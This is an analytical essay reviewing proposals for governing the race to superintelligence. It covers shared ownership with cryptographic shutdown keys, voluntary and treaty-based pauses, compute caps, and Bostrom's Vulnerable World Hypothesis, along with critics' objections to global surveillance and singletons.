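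### Making rivals into shareholders

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) develops the idea of shared ownership of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match humans across most kinds of mental work. Under this proposal, one or more companies would build AGI within rules set by the host government, and investors around the world could buy shares. Rival states could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country, and would receive part of the profits and some votes on how the company was run.

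In the race model, this would lower enmity, because a rival's success would no longer mean a total loss. Bostrom doesn't expect a large effect. He says the shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. China, for example, might fear that the United States would refuse to sell it the most powerful systems, and dividends would not make up for that. But shares might reduce the urgency of rival projects. They could also be enough to persuade rivals to give up those projects if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk for everyone.

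Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several should develop superintelligence. Several would probably bring faster progress and lower prices, but a single company would have more freedom to pause. The host government could give it that freedom by licensing only one developer and pressing other countries to ban competitors. That would require a lot of coercion by one of the rival powers.

Investors would also need to know that the host would not seize the company once it succeeded. Bostrom thinks ordinary property law might protect them better than a treaty. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed to continue their full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. By contrast, the US Constitution requires compensation when the government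 takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets in security crises. The courts would also belong to one of the parties, so a rival state might not trust them with its survival.

He therefore suggests adding a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the company down. If the host country seized the company, the others could make the company's computers useless, which would be a real penalty that didn't depend on superintelligence. But the safeguard would work only if the host could not remove it, and a group of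 keyholders might use it to extort concessions.

### Pausing by choice

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), his most recent work on pausing, Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for people alive today, setting aside future generations. Waiting allows more safety work, but people continue to die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. In many of his models, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

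The late pause is valuable because researchers would have the actual system to study. Bostrom assumes that safety would improve very quickly for the first weeks or months, fairly quickly for about a year, and more slowly after that. In a close race, this is also when stopping would be hardest.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause on its own and use up some of its lead. This needs no new authority and ends naturally when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. He is more wary of a worldwide ban, because countries might secretly cheat, and tight enforcement could make the ban permanent or lead toward global totalitarianism.

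Anthropic, a leading American AI company, recently delayed its own work without an incident forcing it to. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

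The delay shows that a developer in a close race can slow down a little without a treaty. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause in Bostrom's example, and Anthropic's competitors have no obligation to do the same. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

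Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei's essay. The forecasting group considers the essay a step in the right direction, but not a large enough one. Its main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. The group proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and the group disagree largely about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A developer's lead over its rivals might be long enough if this takes a few months, but not if it takes many years.

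### A treaty before the AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one of the deals that Lifland recommends. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

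The agreement would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation.

Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips made by a few manufacturers. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips and monitor how their owners used them. Bostrom worries that digital minds could develop weapons with little physical trace, but this worry is therefore less pressing before superintelligence exists, while AI still depends on large, conspicuous data centres.

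A fixed limit on computation becomes less protective over time, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Such a ban seems much harder to verify, since a few researchers are easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and AI is to start speeding up its own development. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

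The coalition could use sanctions and export controls against smaller countries and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The United States and China would be harder to punish, and each would be deterred mainly by the prospect that the other would resume its own work or attack the forbidden project. As with the nuclear treaty, the threat to resume works only if the other side can still catch up. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a secret project well before it gave the cheater a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody knows how much warning would be enough.

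## How strong is the case for a power above states, and what could go wrong?

A treaty against building superintelligence would deal with one dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks whether the world also needs a general power to restrain states, since nobody knows which invention will be dangerous next. This is his fullest argument for enforcement, but he discusses AI mainly as a surveillance tool and a possible source of danger. He doesn't propose superintelligence as the enforcer, and he says very little about whether AI could fill that role.

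### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a ball can't be put back once drawn. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5% of humanity.

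The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or status, while a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

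If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the few people willing to use one would be enough to ruin civilization, and the remedy would be much better policing. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors, usually states, that have the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

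### The safe first strike

The main example of a Type-2a vulnerability is a hypothetical version of the Cold War. In reality, each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack by the mid-1960s, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and if nobody could have detected a launch in time. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and the other would have lost everything.

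An example with invented numbers shows why this is so dangerous. Suppose a state scores 10 if peace lasts, 8 if it strikes first and 0 if its rival does. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, its expected score from waiting is 10 × (1 − *q*), so striking first is better once *q* exceeds 0.2. If retaliation reduced the score for striking first to 1, *q* would have to exceed 0.9. The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear of an attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

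In this example, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither state would attack if it were sure the other would not. That could change if war also brought material gains, for instance because new manufacturing methods made raw materials much more valuable. If the score for striking first rose to 11, a state would do better to attack even if it were certain that its rival would keep the peace.

The example has some basis in history. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the United States knew where the Soviet submarines were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. President Kennedy later said the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two, although some prominent scholars think the risk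 of nuclear war has always been very low.

A Type-2a vulnerability can also involve a gamble that no one wants to take. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have led them to go ahead. In a note, he says that a race to superintelligence could become a real example, with a more reckless developer in Germany's place.

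### What would restrain a state

The best-known part of the paper is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. It might stop a lone bomb-maker, but a government that controls everything inside its borders can still attack its neighbours, and that control may make it better at doing so. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

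Surveillance could help indirectly by making arms treaties easier to verify. But a government's own cameras are poor evidence that it isn't cheating unless outsiders can check the recordings. Bostrom finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would on balance make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse if there is no reliable way to settle international disputes.

Bostrom writes that "the solution becomes trivial" with effective global governance, which could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, a global institution could order all states to dismantle their weapons, then inspect as intrusively as necessary to ensure that nobody rebuilt them. Or it could keep its own arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried. It could also compel states to police their own people. If a single release of some pathogen could kill billions, he argues,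 the world could not accept even one state that failed to prevent it, including one that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy.

Even if the rule is trivial, setting up an institution to enforce it would be hard, because states that won't sign a disarmament treaty have much the same reasons to refuse to create an authority that could disarm them. Bostrom admits that he says little about such difficulties.

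The power Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent only the failures of coordination that could devastate civilization, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction. It could leave other matters to states. But it wouldn't have to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to be so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. This follows because he asks only whether somebody could stop the disaster. For rival powers that want a neutral enforcer of their agreements, such dominance by one superpower is close to the outcome they most fear.

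### Why not wait?

Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they did nothing until a black ball appeared. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Perhaps a greater danger would make governments more willing to act. They did agree in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But a more dangerous weapon could also give states a stronger reason to cheat or stay out of an agreement.

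Negotiation is slow as well. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. There could be little time between the first clear sign of danger and the last chance to act, and that chance could even pass while people can still plausibly deny the danger.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, turn this concern into a goal for AI policy, which they call conditional stabilization. If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody should stabilize it in time. If the world never comes close to such a failure, the goal requires nothing drastic. But nobody knows in advance whether it will, so the means of stabilizing it may have to exist beforehand. They mention means such as establishing a singleton, monitoring the whole world intensively, and strictly suppressing dangerous technology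 or knowledge.

Some of the preparation they suggest is modest, such as working harder on existing global problems to gain practice for larger ones. More controversially, they say preparation could also mean preferring a path of AI development that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, for use if the world needed stabilizing.

The condition governs when the actor should use its power, but the actor would have that power all along. Bostrom and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. They also observe that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, which is a reason to keep power widely spread. They do not explain how to reconcile these points with giving one actor the power to overrule everyone else.

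### How a good enforcer could go bad

The 2006 note on singletons explains why the failure of a power above states would be much worse than the failure of one state. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, Bostrom observes, other countries may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions may gradually reach it, and more successful societies offer its reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it in these ways. A good one could deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself, but only for as long as it wanted to.

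Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while its opponents were still strong. If the singleton turned out to be a tyranny, it might last forever. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could, in some situations, require sacrifices and be risky too.

In 2019 Bostrom described more specific dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on people who now escape its notice. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become more guarded and conventional, even if nobody persecuted them. Global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity among states. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

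One compromise would be to build a surveillance system in advance but leave most of its powers unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate those powers. His partial remedy is structured transparency, in which several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed where possible. This could restrain a dishonest official, but it would do little against a ruler who controlled all the parties. He acknowledges that faults might appear only after some normal use, and that even a well-run system might inspire copies without the safeguards. But building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being started in a panic.

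*Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats permanent world tyranny as an existential risk and proposes comparing it with the other existential risks that a world government would reduce. Suppose that a world government would lower the chance of some other catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that permanent tyranny would be equally bad. A safeguard against tyranny that cut its chance from 30% to 20% would be a great improvement, but the government would still not be worth creating. A smaller cut, from 12% to 8%, would make it worth creating.

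Nobody has reliable figures for this comparison. The essay tentatively concludes from history that dictatorships are not very stable and that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent transition. If so, a singleton that grew by consent would be safer than one that began with conquest. But earlier dictatorships had foreign rivals, and isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan are not much like a modern world government.

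Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether this reason outweighs the dangers.

### Is the danger real?

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of space colonization Bostrom had used, thinks this approach is lopsided. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) notes that Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance but said almost nothing about its costs, on the grounds that they were already well known. Hanson objects that the future could bring unfamiliar costs as well. This criticism is fair, and Bostrom's disclaimer answers it only in part. The disclaimer keeps him from claiming too much, but it also means that nobody can use the paper alone to justify a world authority.

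Hanson also says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. But the index also rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, so the evidence counts much more against a growing danger from individuals than against one from states.

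Even a reassuring record might be weak evidence of safety. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands made of magnesium grains, thinly coated with oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread. They would have had no historical evidence of the danger. The example shows that a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants knowing it, but gives no reason to think that Earth is vulnerable. Nielsen calls the opposite of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis, and believes that the disagreement between them underlies many disputes about existential risk.

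Hanson's more general worry is that, as the legal saying goes, "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support either more governance or less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He would prioritize improving governance, so that the world could gain its benefits with fewer drawbacks. That advice is sensible, but it offers little help to two states that already fear a first strike.

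### Who would hold the power?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with who would control a global protector. Their main target is the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed that security policy should protect humanity as a whole, but they also criticize Bostrom. They draw on the theory of securitization, which holds that leaders can justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. At the global level, someone has to decide what counts as humanity's interest. Hobson and Corry fear that a dominant power would pass off its own interests as everyone's, or that "a global security elite" would extend existing international hierarchies. They add that a risk, unlike a direct threat, can be distant and uncertain, so emergency measures against every possible risk might spread into all of politics.

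Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only in proportion to the danger. This is a good reply to the charge that Bostrom favours total surveillance whatever the facts, but it doesn't settle who would measure the danger. The dominant superpower would itself decide when an emergency was dire enough, and it would gain authority by deciding that one was.

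Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that being able to solve a problem does not make a government willing to solve it. Governments could already end wasteful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies within their borders, but many keep paying them because influential groups benefit. A world state would face similar pressures. To stay in control, it might also crush dissent, block inventions that could create new rivals, and seek out dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok points out that states have carried out the mass killings that come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation, often against their own people. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population.

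One critic goes too far in suggesting that Bostrom would monitor everyone on Earth if there were even a small chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis was true. The passage he relies on concerns a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release. Bostrom also says in a note that an AI police force able to suppress all resistance, together with robots able to replace workers, might remove the restraints on a ruler willing to kill much of the population. He thinks such a ruler would often have less reason to do so, being secure and rich. This is somewhat reassuring if rulers kill to keep power or gain resources, but not if they kill for an ideology.

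An AI enforcer whose only aim was to carry out a treaty might seem to solve the problem of will, if each rival could verify that aim. Tabarrok, answering a reader, says that imagining a superintelligence with the right goals doesn't help us predict what would happen if existing states acquired more AI surveillance.

### Other ways to stabilize the world

Tabarrok would rely more on innovation. In his example, an urn contains one black ball and one antidote to it. People who draw the balls one at a time at random will get the black ball first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they never face the danger without the antidote. He concludes that broad, rapid progress can reduce risk as long as every dangerous technology has an antidote.

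The Cold War gives this some support. Missile submarines served as an antidote to the first strike, and no world authority had to impose them. But the superpowers did not have a reasonably secure ability to retaliate until about two decades after the first bomb, and better tracking could take it away. An antidote also takes time to deploy after it is invented. A pathogen needs to be released only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. One rival's protection may even endanger the other. Bostrom notes that enough missiles in hardened silos could guarantee a state's ability to retaliate, but that such a large arsenal might also let it strike first safely.

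Ćirković proposes two measures to add to Bostrom's. Researchers could map the technologies that might be possible, so that they could recognize black balls and leave them in the urn. Governments could also work against totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes many of the people who might want to destroy civilization. Heavy surveillance could radicalize more people, which would then seem to justify still more surveillance. These proposals deal mainly with individuals. Among states, a map might help negotiators ban a destabilizing weapon before anyone had invested in it, but an ambitious government could also use the map to find weapons to develop.

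Changing motives may be more useful with states than with terrorists. Some Type-1 technologies would be disastrous if even one person wanted to use them, whereas a Type-2a danger may depend on only two governments. Bostrom says a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such relations would be hard to achieve, though easier than changing the minds of almost everyone who wants to cause destruction.

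Bostrom also recommends starting with limited measures, such as strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of dangerous technologies could help, as agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether to go further. Bostrom warns that limited measures protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that a general defence may require fundamental changes in governance. Tabarrok thinks a state powerful enough to provide that defence would probably be the greater danger.
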